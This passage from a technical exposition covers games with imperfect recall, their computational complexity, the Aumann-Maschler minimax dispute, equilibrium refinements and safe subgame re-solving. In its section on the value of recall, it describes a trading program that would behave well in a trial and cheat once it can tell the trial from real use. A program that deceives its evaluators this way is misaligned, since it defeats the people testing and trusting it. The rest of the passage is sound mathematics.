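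In the game of matching bits, these three arrangements guarantee the team 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. Talking during play can help the team more than a plan agreed in advance if one partner learns something. If the first partner could see the opponent's bit, the team would always win with private talk. With only a prior plan, the second partner would still have to guess, and the team could guarantee no more than 1/2.

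*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies the highest payoff a team can guarantee against a single opponent when its members randomise independently. It shows that if the members use strategies that achieve this guarantee, the opponent has a strategy that forms a Nash equilibrium with theirs. In the matching game, all three players toss fair coins in this equilibrium, and the team earns 1/4.

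This is consistent with the result that a single forgetful player has no equilibrium in the same game. When everyone tosses a coin, no partner can gain by changing alone, because the other partner's pick would still match only half the time. Both would gain by switching together to 1, which would earn them 1/2, but they cannot confer to arrange it. A single player can change both picks at once.

The team can also end up in a worse equilibrium. If both partners always pick 1 and the opponent always picks 0, the team earns 0, and neither partner can improve on that alone. No equilibrium gives the team more than 1/4, because the opponent's best response holds the team to the minimum that its own strategies guarantee. The team-maxmin equilibrium is therefore the best one for the team. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result to games with infinitely many strategies,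 under certain conditions on the strategy sets and the continuity of the payoffs.

We can also treat a forgetful player as a team, with a separate agent for each information set. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, build on this idea to define four kinds of equilibrium, and every finite game has at least one of each kind. These conditions are weaker than Nash's because the player may still gain by changing several moves together.

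### What a memory is worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much perfect recall changes a player's payoff. They split the player's information sets only where the records differ, so that the player remembers what they once knew but learns nothing new. In one of their games, a lone player has an expected payoff of 2/3 without perfect recall and 3/2 with it. The payoff rises to 2 if the player also sees the chance move, but that increase comes from new information. In the matching game, perfect recall doubles the player's best guarantee from 1/4 to 1/2.

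In a one-player game, forgetting can lower the best payoff the player can get only if the game has absentmindedness or chance moves. Without either, some pure strategy leads to the best outcome, and the player can follow it without remembering anything.

In a zero-sum game a better memory, like any extra information, never lowers a player's guarantee. In other games it can hurt every player. Berker and colleagues describe an investor, Alice, who can give a trading program, Bobble, a free trial before trusting it with her money. If Bobble cheats in the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it cheats later, it keeps all the money. If Bobble cannot tell the trial from the real investment, it does best to behave honestly in both, because cheating would probably be exposed in the trial. Alice therefore trusts it, and both gain. With perfect recall, Bobble can tell the two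 apart, so it would behave well in the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice foresees this and does not invest, so both lose that gain.

Designers of game-playing programs sometimes make them forget on purpose. Tewolde and colleagues explain that a poker program that ignores unimportant details of earlier betting can use a finer model of the current situation. The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em used simplified versions of the game with this kind of forgetting.

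### What forgetting costs in computation

In 1992 the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed that the maximin problem is much harder when players forget. They gave a method for games with perfect recall, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. They also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player without perfect recall can guarantee a given payoff. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found such a method.

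A game built from a logical formula shows where the difficulty comes from. Each clause of the formula names three variables and a required value, true or false, for each. An assignment of values satisfies a clause if at least one of its variables has the required value. Deciding whether one assignment can satisfy all the clauses is a standard NP-hard problem. In the game, the opponent secretly picks a clause, and the player has to give a value for each of its variables in turn, without knowing the clause or recalling the earlier questions. The player wins if these values satisfy the clause. The player has one information set per variable, so a pure strategy is an assignment, and the player can guarantee a win exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. A player who remembered the earlier questions could often work out the clause and could give the same variable different values in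 different clauses.

The problem remains NP-hard even without an opponent or any chance moves. *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, by Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, has an absentminded player pick the clause. With $m=2^k$ clauses, the player first makes $k$ pairs of left-or-right choices, all in one information set. A pair of equal choices ends the game with payoff 0, while "left, right" stands for 0 and "right, left" for 1, so $k$ valid pairs name a clause. The player then gives values for the clause's three variables and wins 1 if they satisfy it. A player who goes left with probability $p$ reaches any given clause with probability $(p(1-p))^k$, which is at most $1/m^2$. Summed over the $m$ clauses, the expected payoff is at most $1/m$, and the player can reach $1/m$ only by satisfying every clause.

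This kind of game is easy to solve with pure strategies, because one only has to check whether the player can reach each ending by always making the same move in the same information set. But an absentminded player needs behaviour strategies to do well, and these make the game hard to solve.

Exact solutions may not even consist of fractions. Koller and Megiddo found a two-player game in which the maximin behaviour strategy uses irrational probabilities, and Hansen and colleagues give a simpler game with one player. The player chooses left or right three times without knowing how many choices have already gone by. Three lefts cost 2, three rights cost 1, and anything else costs nothing. If the player goes left with probability $p$, the expected payoff is

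$$-2p^3-(1-p)^3,$$

which is highest at $p=\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$, where the player loses about 0.34. The best pure strategy, always going right, loses 1.

Such payoffs are polynomials in the move probabilities, and Gimbert and colleagues show that every polynomial arises in this way. To represent $3x^2+5xy-8y^2-1$, for example, chance picks one of the four terms with equal probability. The player then makes one move for each factor of $x$ or $y$ in that term, choosing "left" with probability $x$ in one information set and $y$ in another. Going left every time earns four times the term's coefficient, to offset the one-in-four chance of drawing that term, and going right at any point earns nothing. Solving a game with one forgetful player therefore amounts to maximising an arbitrary polynomial over variables between 0 and 1.

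Later work has identified the complexity classes of these problems more exactly. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer with an instant solver for NP problems could solve quickly. Researchers believe that all three classes contain problems harder than any in NP.

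When both players in a two-player zero-sum game are forgetful, the difficulty of finding a maximin strategy depends on how they may randomise. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete with mixed strategies and Σ₂ᵖ-complete with behaviour strategies, for games without absentmindedness in which players always know how many moves have gone by. Tewolde and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies, allowing for a very small error, is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even in two-player zero-sum games without chance moves in which only one player forgets.

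| Question | Difficulty | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Can a lone forgetful player reach a given payoff, without absentmindedness? | NP-complete | Koller and Megiddo |
| The same with absentmindedness | ∃ℝ-complete | Gimbert and colleagues |
| Maximin for two forgetful players, mixed strategies | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Carminati and colleagues |
| Maximin for two forgetful players, behaviour strategies | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Carminati and colleagues |
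| Does an equilibrium in behaviour strategies exist, up to a very small error? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Tewolde and colleagues |

The difficulty remains even when a player forgets only their own earlier moves, which is the mildest kind of forgetting. The player in the matching game forgets only this much, and the game still has no equilibrium. Gimbert and colleagues show that solving a two-player game in which one player forgets in this way and the other has perfect recall is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number. The square-root problem is not known to be in NP.

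### Algorithms for forgetful players

These results describe the worst case, and recent algorithms do much better when players forget little. Carminati and colleagues convert a game with forgetful players or teams into an equivalent game with perfect recall, which any standard method can then solve. For a team, an imaginary coordinator knows only what all the partners know and tells the next partner what to do in each private situation that partner might be in. Because the coordinator remembers these instructions, the partners can follow a shared random plan without any further device to coordinate them. In the matching game, the coordinator tosses a coin and tells each partner in turn to pick the resulting bit.

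The new game can be exponentially larger than the original, because each instruction has to cover every private situation. Carminati and colleagues reduce its size by merging the parts that different lines of play have in common. The merged game needs on the order of $|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$ entries, where $|H|$ is the number of positions in the original game, $b$ is the largest number of moves at any position, and $k$ measures how much a player can forget or how much partners can know that their teammates do not. They also show that the dependence on $b$ is essentially unavoidable, under a widely held assumption about how hard logical problems are. In their experiments on standard team games, the method was much faster than earlier ones when $k$ was low.

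If the partners or the forgetful player cannot share a random plan, a different method is necessary. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, use the link with polynomials. To prove that a payoff $f(x)$ never exceeds $t$, it is enough to write $t-f(x)$ as a sum of squares, since squares are never negative. In the absentminded game in which a player has to choose two different moves in the right order, the payoff is $x(1-x)$, and

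$$\tfrac14-x(1-x)=\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2,$$

so no behaviour strategy earns more than 1/4. In larger games the proof may also have to use the fact that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A computer can search efficiently for such proofs if the degree of the polynomials is limited, and raising the limit gives better bounds at the cost of larger computations.

For one player, the bounds converge to the best payoff. If the game has no absentmindedness, the bounds reach that payoff at a degree that depends on the number of information sets. For several players, the method either finds an equilibrium in behaviour strategies or proves that none exists, and it finishes in finitely many steps for almost all games.

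Even when players forget, an equilibrium exists if each player's payoff is a concave function of that player's own move probabilities, by a theorem that J. B. Rosen published in 1965. Concavity means that averaging two strategies move by move never earns less than the average of their payoffs. The matching game is not concave, since averaging the two best strategies halves the payoff. Leon, Sakos and colleagues proved in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) that checking whether a game is concave is NP-hard when some player's payoff has degree three or more in that player's own probabilities. Their method, which searches for sums of squares, can still confirm concavity for almost all concave games. For a game that is not concave, it can find the closest game whose concavity such sums can prove.

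## Whether the guarantee still holds once play has begun

Maximin and equilibrium strategies coincide when players compare complete strategies before the game starts. During play a player learns more, for example that the opponent has bet, and can look for the best guarantee again from that point. In *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972), Aumann and Maschler argued that this may give a different answer. They accepted the minimax solution for a game given as a payoff matrix, but doubted that it is always convincing for a game given by its rules, even when no player forgets anything.

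### Answering a bet

In the one-card betting game, player 2's only optimal strategy is to call a bet two times in three. With this strategy, once player 1 has bet, player 2 on average loses 5/3 if the card is High and wins 1 if it is Low. Player 2 cannot rule out that player 1 bets only with High, in which case player 2 loses 5/3 on average whenever player 1 bets.

Player 2 loses 1 by folding, whichever card player 1 holds, and calling with any positive probability increases the expected loss if that card is High. A player 2 who applies maximin again after the bet will therefore always fold. Maximin applied before the deal rules this out, because always folding can lose 1 per hand, while the optimal strategy loses at most 1/3 on average.

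Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, found the same two numbers in a slightly larger game. Player 1 sees a card, High or Low with equal probability, and can drop out or raise by one or two units. Player 2 sees the raise and folds or calls. Player 1's payoffs are as follows.

| Player 1's move | Player 2 folds | Player 2 calls, High | Player 2 calls, Low |
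|---|---|---|---|
| raise by one | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| raise by two | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Dropping out gives a payoff of 0. In optimal play, player 1 raises by two with every High and two-thirds of Lows, and player 2 calls that raise a third of the time. If player 1 instead raises by two only with High and player 2 still calls a third of the time, player 2 loses $\tfrac13\cdot3+\tfrac23\cdot1=\tfrac53$ on average per raise, compared with 1 by always folding.

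### Which half of the argument survives

Let $s^*$ and $t^*$ be optimal strategies, and let $I$ be an information set of player 1 that they reach with positive probability. Write $V(s,t\mid I)$ for player 1's expected payoff once play has reached $I$. Ponssard compares two inequalities:

$$V(s,t^*\mid I)\le V(s^*,t^*\mid I)\ \text{ for every } s,$$

$$V(s^*,t^*\mid I)\le V(s^*,t\mid I)\ \text{ for every } t.$$

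The strategy $s^*$ is still a best response to $t^*$ by the equilibrium inequality, which compares different $s$. It also still guarantees its payoff whatever player 2 does, by the maximin inequality, which compares different $t$.

The equilibrium inequality still holds at every such information set. If player 1 had a better way to continue from $I$ against $t^*$, switching to it only there would raise player 1's expected payoff in the whole game, so $s^*$ would not have been a best response.

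The maximin inequality can fail because a different strategy $t$ may also change the moves before $I$, and so how likely each position in $I$ is. In the one-card game, where player 2 has to answer, player 1 causes this failure by deciding not to bluff. That makes High more likely after a bet, and player 2 cannot see this change.

With perfect information, $I$ is a single position, so player 2's earlier moves are known and only later moves can hurt player 1. If some later moves held player 1 below $V(s^*,t^*\mid I)$, player 2 could have planned them before play and done better against $s^*$, which is impossible in an equilibrium. Both inequalities therefore hold at every position that optimal play reaches. Ponssard concluded that both are guaranteed only in games of perfect information. He suggested that the minimax principle mainly suits games in matrix form, and pointed out that von Neumann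 and Morgenstern repeatedly described their theory as static.

### Aumann and Maschler's main example

Kono (2013), in *Nash Equilibrium vs. Maximin Strategy*, describes Aumann and Maschler's main example in general form. A chance move selects one of two branches. In one branch player 1 chooses between two moves, and in the other player 1 has no choice. Player 2 then chooses between two moves without knowing the branch or player 1's move. Aumann and Maschler found it strange that player 1's equilibrium probabilities depend on the other branch's probability and payoffs, even though player 1 knows when choosing that the other branch did not occur.

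For example, suppose that with probability 2/3 both players choose left or right, and player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. With probability 1/3 only player 2 chooses, and player 1 wins 1 if player 2 picks left and 0 if player 2 picks right. If player 1 picks left with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $\tfrac23q+\tfrac13$ when player 2 always picks left and $\tfrac23(1-q)$ when player 2 always picks right. The two are equal at $q=\tfrac14$, which guarantees player 1 an expected payoff of 1/2, the value of the game. Player 2's optimal strategy is to toss a fair coin.

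If player 1 learns that the matching branch has occurred, choosing left one time in four guarantees only 1/4 there, because player 2 might always pick left. Tossing a fair coin guarantees 1/2. But always tossing a coin guarantees only 1/3 before the game starts, because player 2 can always pick right, which gives player 1 nothing in the other branch.

In the matching branch, the coin earns 1/2 whatever player 2 does, which is also what the optimal strategy earns there against an optimal opponent. The whole loss from switching to the coin falls in the branch that player 1 knows has not occurred, which makes the optimal strategy awkward to defend in this case.

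### Is the fault in maximin or in applying it twice?

The paper led to a dispute in the journal *Management Science*. P. T. Taylor replied in 1972 with a note, "Resolution of a Paradox". In *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, Davis (1974) wrote that the matters Aumann and Maschler had questioned were long considered settled. Maschler and Aumann (1974) answered both in *Response to Taylor's "Resolution of a Paradox"*, and Owen (1974) clarified his own position in the same issue, in *A Discussion of Minimax*.

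The one-card game shows what the second calculation leaves out. The table gives player 2's average loss when player 1 always bets with High and plays Low in one of three ways. The loss per hand includes hands in which player 1 folds and player 2 wins 1.

| Player 1 bets with Low | Probability of a bet | Loss per bet, optimal strategy | Loss per bet, always folding | Loss per hand, optimal strategy | Loss per hand, always folding |
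|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1/2 | 5/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| one time in three | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| always | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Player 2 can lose 5/3 per bet only if player 1 never bluffs. In that case player 1 folds half of all hands, and player 2's winnings from those hands reduce the average loss to $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac53-\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac13$ per hand. Maximin applied after the bet includes the damage player 1 can do by not bluffing but leaves out what player 1 loses on the folded hands. It also treats folding as safe, although player 1 has reason to bluff with every Low if player 2 folds habitually.

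The guarantee before play is therefore correct, but it is an average over the whole game for a player who carries out the whole plan. The plan may not give the best worst case at each information set. A player who plans to recalculate midway has a different strategy from the start, and its guarantee is lower, with a loss of 1 instead of 1/3 in the one-card game and a gain of 1/3 instead of 1/2 in the matching example. Raghavan cites Aumann and Maschler for the more general point that reducing a game to a matrix can lose information about the original game.

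This answer is convincing for someone who can commit to a plan, or who plays often enough for both branches to occur, but not for a player who is already in one branch, will play only once and cares only about what can still happen. Kono sides with that player and recommends recalculating maximin once the player has learned the result of the chance move. He proves that when the maximin and equilibrium strategies both require randomising, they give the same payoff in games of this form, but an equilibrium strategy that is not also a maximin strategy can yield less if the opponent deviates.

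The dispute resembles a known problem in games where the players' interests are not opposed. After the chance move, player 1 considers only the matching branch, while player 2 must still consider both, so their expected payoffs no longer sum to zero. Ponssard therefore describes optimal behaviour strategies as equilibrium strategies in a "non-zero sum" sense. Harsanyi called a game "unprofitable" if mutual maximin play gives each player as much as equilibrium play. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) reports that Harsanyi considered maximin the rational choice in such games. Aumann wrote in 1985 that it was "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" there. In experiments by Morgan and Sefton, people sometimes chose maximin strategies and sometimes equilibrium strategies.

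### Replies to a mistake

Even the equilibrium inequality gives no protection at information sets that optimal play never reaches. Ponssard gives a small example with open information in *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (1974). Player 1 can end the game with a payoff of 0 or let player 2 decide whether player 1 wins 1 or loses 1. Player 1 should end the game. If player 1 continues, player 2 should make player 1 lose, but a strategy that lets player 1 win up to half the time is also optimal, because player 1 still can't gain by continuing and the expected payoff under optimal play stays 0.

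Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer noticed this problem when they computed optimal strategies with their program GALA. Miltersen and Sørensen quote Koller and Pfeffer's illustration in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (2007). A player is sure of winning $1, and the opponent then makes a mistake that would let the player win $10,000 immediately. A maximin strategy may ignore the chance and keep playing for the $1.

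With open information, subgame perfection solves this problem. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts from a position alone in its information set, includes everything that can follow, and does not split any later information set. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms an equilibrium in every subgame. With perfect information, every position starts a subgame, and backward induction finds such an equilibrium. Subgame perfection requires player 2 to make player 1 lose in Ponssard's small game, and to call every bet with Low in the face-up one-card game.

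In a zero-sum game, a player who insists on subgame perfection does not lower their guaranteed payoff, because all optimal strategies have the same guarantee. Subgame perfection only increases what the player earns from certain mistakes by the opponent. In games that are not zero-sum, it can also change the result of play. In the open version of Chicken, it rules out the equilibrium in which player 1 stops because player 2 plans to go whatever happens.

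With hidden information there may be no subgame smaller than the whole game. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, illustrate this with the game Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles 52 cards. Player 1 can end the game without payment or offer player 2 $1,000 for saying correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 1 should end it, since an offer risks $1,000 with nothing to gain. The game theory program Gambit found an equilibrium in which player 2, if given the offer, always answers yes, which is right only one time in 52. Player 2 cannot tell whether the ace is on top, so no subgame starts at that decision and subgame perfection does not exclude this answer.

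### Beliefs and small mistakes

David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium, which assigns a belief to every information set, meaning a probability for each position in it. Every move must be a best reply given these beliefs and the later strategies. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are the limit of the probabilities that arise when players make every possible move with at least some small probability, as that probability shrinks to zero. In Guess-the-Ace, player 1 has not seen the card and so cannot make the mistake more often with one card than with another. Player 2 must therefore believe the ace is on top with probability 1/52, and answer no.

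Beliefs do less to determine the best response to a mistake when the player who made it has private information. Ponssard's revised paper uses the game with two raises again, but High now comes up only one time in three. Raising by one is still a mistake with either card. In player 2's optimal strategies, the probability of calling this raise ranges from 1/2 to 2/3. If player 2 called more often, player 1 would earn more with High from the small raise than from the large one. If player 2 called less often, the small raise would become profitable with Low.

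Player 2 is willing to mix between calling and folding only if they believe the card is High with probability 2/3, since calling then loses $2\cdot\tfrac23-\tfrac13=1$ on average, the same as folding. That belief is correct only if player 1 makes this mistake four times as often with High as with Low. Ponssard calls this the assumption of a "tricky opponent".

If player 2 instead assumes a "stupid opponent" who is equally likely to make the mistake with either card, High still has probability 1/3. Calling then costs nothing on average, so player 2 should always call. But if player 1 knows this, raising by one with High earns 2, more than the 5/3 from the large raise, so doing so is no longer a mistake.

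Ponssard compares three ways to choose among the optimal replies. All three force player 1 to make the mistake with a small probability that then shrinks to zero, but they differ in how player 1 can divide this probability between the cards. The last two columns show player 1's loss from raising by one instead of playing optimally.

| What player 1 has to do | Player 2 calls with probability | Player 1's loss with High | Player 1's loss with Low |
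|---|---|---|---|
| make the mistake at least a little with each card | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| make it with probabilities for the two cards that add up to a small minimum | 8/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |
| make it often enough that player 2 sees the small raise with a small minimum probability | 5/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

All three replies are optimal in the original game, so there is no basis in that game for preferring one. Ponssard shows that only the last rule, which Harsanyi suggested, penalises the mistake whatever card player 1 holds. None of these rules resolves Aumann and Maschler's objection, because the one-card game has only one equilibrium. Every refinement selects it, and player 2 still risks a loss of 5/3 after a bet.

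A sequential equilibrium strategy exploits mistakes an opponent has already made, but may not exploit mistakes the opponent could still make. Miltersen and Sørensen show this in a version of Kuhn's three-card poker that allows one raise. Player 1 holds the ace and checks, and player 2 bets. Under the computed strategy, player 1 then calls, despite having the best card and being able to raise. Raising dominates calling here, because it earns the same against a sensible opponent, who would fold to the raise, and more against an opponent who might wrongly call it.

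A normal-form perfect equilibrium excludes such dominated strategies in two-player games, but it can allow a careless reply to a past mistake. Suppose that in Guess-the-Ace player 1 can give player 2 another $1,000 after the answer. Player 2 may then answer yes, hoping that player 1 makes this gift only after a yes. Normal-form perfection allows an answer based on this hope, but sequential equilibrium does not. A quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Eric van Damme introduced in 1984, is both sequential and normal-form perfect. Its players allow for others' possible future mistakes but not for their own.

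Selten's extensive-form perfect equilibrium makes players allow for their own future mistakes as well, which can lead to different choices even without an opponent. In an example from Ganzfried (2026), *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, a player can take a payoff of 1 at once, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. A player who expects to make no later mistake is indifferent between stopping and continuing, but one who allows for even a tiny chance of choosing 0 by accident should stop.

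Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium also requires worse mistakes to be much rarer. If one option earns less than another, its probability can be at most $\varepsilon$ times that of the better one, and the equilibrium is the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The options are complete plans in normal-form proper equilibrium and single moves in extensive-form proper equilibrium.

### Which refinements a computer can find quickly

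In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, a computer can now find all these refinements in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Ganzfried lists the results by year, and the latest is his own, on extensive-form proper equilibrium.

| Refinement | How it treats mistakes | Polynomial-time method |
|---|---|---|
| sequential | beliefs come from vanishingly rare mistakes | 2006 |
| normal-form perfect | players may choose any complete plan by mistake | 2006 |
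| normal-form proper | the same, with worse plans much rarer | 2008 |
| quasi-perfect | players ignore their own future mistakes | 2010 |
| extensive-form perfect | players allow for their own future mistakes | 2017 |
| one-sided quasi-perfect | only one player makes mistakes | 2021 |
| quasi-proper | like quasi-perfect, with worse moves much rarer | 2021 |
| observable perfect | only publicly visible moves can be mistakes | 2023 |
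| extensive-form proper | like extensive-form perfect, with worse moves much rarer | 2026 |

Miltersen and Sørensen found the first four. For quasi-perfect equilibrium, they require every sequence of $k$ moves by the same player to have probability at least $\varepsilon^k$. They then solve the game with a linear program for all sufficiently small $\varepsilon$ at once, and let $\varepsilon$ go to zero.

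The probabilities have to be divided before the limit is taken. In Ganzfried's single-player example, his method gives continuing a probability of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and continuing and then choosing 1 a probability of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)^2$. Both go to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so their limits do not determine what the player should do after continuing. Dividing the second by the first gives $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which goes to 1, so the player should choose 1.

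At an information set with $m$ moves, Ganzfried's method allows only the probabilities $1,\varepsilon,\dots,\varepsilon^{m-1}$ in any order, scaled to add up to one, and mixtures of the resulting distributions. The best choice within these limits gives each worse move at most $\varepsilon$ times the probability of a better one. A linear program of polynomial size can express the limits without listing every ordering, and the final probabilities are exact fractions.

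Zhang and colleagues found another polynomial-time method for normal-form proper equilibrium in 2026. *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2026) extends the computation of this equilibrium to games with any number of players and any payoffs. Hou, Cao and Dang add a logarithmic or entropy term to the payoffs, which keeps all probabilities positive, and follow the solutions as this term shrinks to zero. The method ran efficiently in their experiments, but it has no polynomial limit on its running time.

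## Why a position cannot be solved by itself

With open information, backward induction gives every position one number, which depends only on what can still happen from there. A chess program can therefore look some moves ahead from the current position and ignore how the game got there. Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote such a program in 1948 (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025, *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*). This method fails with hidden information, and player 2's decision after a bet in the one-card betting game shows why.

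### Player 2's reply to a bet

Suppose player 1 has bet and we try to solve the rest of the game by itself. Player 2 loses 1 by folding. If High has probability $b$, calling loses $2b-2(1-b)=4b-2$ on average, so the position is worth $\min(1,\,4b-2)$ to player 1. But $b$ depends on how often player 1 bets with Low, not on anything that happens after the bet. The position is worth 0 if player 1 bluffs with every Low, and 1 if player 1 bluffs with at most one Low in three.

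After a bet, High has probability greater than 1/2, because player 1 bets with High more often than with Low. If we used the odds from the deal, where High has probability 1/2, calling would break even and folding would lose 1, so the solution would be to always call. Player 1 could then earn 1/2 per hand instead of 1/3 by betting only with High.

In optimal play, the probability of High after a bet is 3/4. Calling then loses as much on average as folding, so every strategy of player 2 solves the small game. Calling two times in three is one solution and always folding is another, but if player 2 always folds, player 1 can bet every hand and earn 1. Schmid finds the same failure in rock-paper-scissors. If the second player correctly believes that the first is equally likely to have chosen each move, always playing rock is as good as any other reply.

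The calculation goes wrong because it treats the odds as fixed, while player 1 can change them by betting differently. Player 2 therefore has to limit what player 1 earns with each card separately. If player 2 calls with probability $c$, a bet earns $1+c$ with High and $1-3c$ with Low. In optimal play these amounts are 5/3 and −1, so player 2 must keep High to at most 5/3 and Low to at most −1. The limit on High requires $c\le 2/3$ and the limit on Low requires $c\ge 2/3$, so player 2 must call with probability exactly 2/3. Both limits are needed, because the limit on High alone would also allow player 2 to always fold, and the limit on Low alone would also allow always calling.

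The limit of −1 is what player 1 gets by folding a Low, a move that never leads to player 2's decision. If folding a Low lost player 1 only 1/2, player 2's optimal calling probability would drop from 2/3 to 1/2, although nothing after the bet would have changed. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, has a similar example. Player 1 sees how a coin lands and either sells it or makes player 2 guess the side, winning 1 if the guess is wrong and losing 1 if it is right. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time if selling earns player 1 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails, and 75% of the time if those two values are swapped.

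### Solving each possible deal face up

Another shortcut is to imagine every possible deal, solve each one with the cards face up, and combine the answers. In the one-card game, player 2's answers don't form a strategy, since they depend on a card that player 2 can't see. Player 1's answers do form a strategy, but it is never to bluff, which guarantees 0 instead of 1/3. A program that assumes its opponent can see everything makes the same mistake, and Zhang and Sandholm avoid that assumption partly to make bluffing possible.

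Averaging the face-up results can also make a player pay for information they won't get. Suppose High has probability 3/4, and player 2 may pay 1/4 to postpone the decision without learning anything. Postponing then loses 5/4, which is the fee plus the 1 that player 2 loses on average by either calling or folding. In the face-up games, however, player 2 folds against High, losing 1, and calls against Low, winning 2. The average loss is $\tfrac34\cdot1-\tfrac14\cdot2=\tfrac14$, or 1/2 including the fee, so postponing wrongly looks better than deciding at once, which loses 1.

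### Public states and lists of values

To solve the rest of a game separately, we have to start from more than one position. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) defines a public state as the set of all positions that look the same to an outside observer who sees only what both players see. After a bet in the one-card game, the public state contains two positions, one for each card. A player's private state is what that player knows beyond what both players see. Here player 1 has two private states, High and Low, and player 2 has only one.

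A public state becomes a game of its own once we add probabilities for each player's private states. Schmid calculates the probability of a position by multiplying the probability of the chance moves that lead to it by the probabilities that each of the two players, given their private state, makes the required moves. After a bet in the one-card game, the products are 1/2 for High and 1/6 for Low, and dividing each by their sum gives 3/4 and 1/4. In Texas hold'em there are about 1.6 million ways to deal two cards to each of two players, but 1,326 numbers for each player are enough to describe how their play has changed the odds.

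The value of a public state is a list with one entry for each private state. When player 2 calls two times in three, player 1's list after a bet is 5/3 for High and −1 for Low. If player 2 always folds, it is 1 and 1, and if player 2 always calls, it is 2 and −2. When High has probability 3/4 and Low has probability 1/4, all three lists average to 1. We therefore need the separate entries, not just their average, to distinguish a good strategy for player 2 from a bad one.

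The list can also change abruptly while the average hardly changes. If the probability of High is slightly above 3/4, player 2's only solution is to fold and the list is 1 and 1. If it is slightly below, the only solution is to call and the list is 2 and −2. With open information, each player has only one private state, so the list for each position is a single number.

### Safe re-solving

In *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013), Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling showed how to recompute a strategy for part of a game without weakening the overall strategy. The method needs the public state, the re-solving player's probabilities for each private state, and what the opponent could earn in each private state against the old strategy. It does not assume how the opponent has played.

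They built the limits into a new game. Chance first puts the opponent in one of the possible private states. The opponent then either takes the payoff from the old list, which ends the game, or continues into the position. In the one-card game, chance deals player 1 High or Low with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 can take 5/3 with High or −1 with Low, or go on to face player 2's decision. If player 2 calls with probability $c$, player 1 can earn

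$$\tfrac12\max\!\big(\tfrac53,\,1+c\big)+\tfrac12\max\!\big(-1,\,1-3c\big).$$

This reaches its minimum of 1/3 only at $c=2/3$. Any method that solves whole game trees can solve this new game.

The guarantee for the whole game survives because player 1 earns no more than before in any private state. Continuing to this public state is therefore worth no more than before at any of player 1's earlier decisions, however player 1 changes the odds of those states. If the solutions are only approximate, the paper shows that the loss is at most the error of the new solution plus (k − 1) times the error of the original strategy, where k is the number of information sets at the start of the re-solved part.

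Re-solving saves memory because a program can store the lists and recompute the moves when it needs them. It also lets a program examine the current situation in more detail than it could in advance.

### Improving a rough strategy

Many programs compute a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game, before play begins and try to improve it during play. The exploitability of a strategy is the amount by which its guarantee falls short of the value of the game. Safe re-solving ensures that exploitability does not rise, but may also prevent it from falling.

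Suppose player 2's blueprint is to call half of all bets. Player 1 then earns 3/2 by betting with High and −1/2 by betting with Low, an average of 1/2 per hand. If these numbers become the limits on what player 1 may earn with High and with Low, player 2 cannot change the blueprint, because calling more often would let player 1 earn more with High, and calling less often would let player 1 earn more with Low. The limits therefore rule out the optimal strategy, under which player 1 would earn 1/6 more with High and 1/2 less with Low.

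In other games the limits are too loose. Kubíček and colleagues describe a game in which player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 for matching the choice, 0 for not matching it, and −1 for forfeiting. A blueprint that forfeits half the time and otherwise picks heads earns 0 against heads and −1/2 against tails. Safe re-solving may return this same blueprint, including the forfeits, because the blueprint satisfies its own limits.

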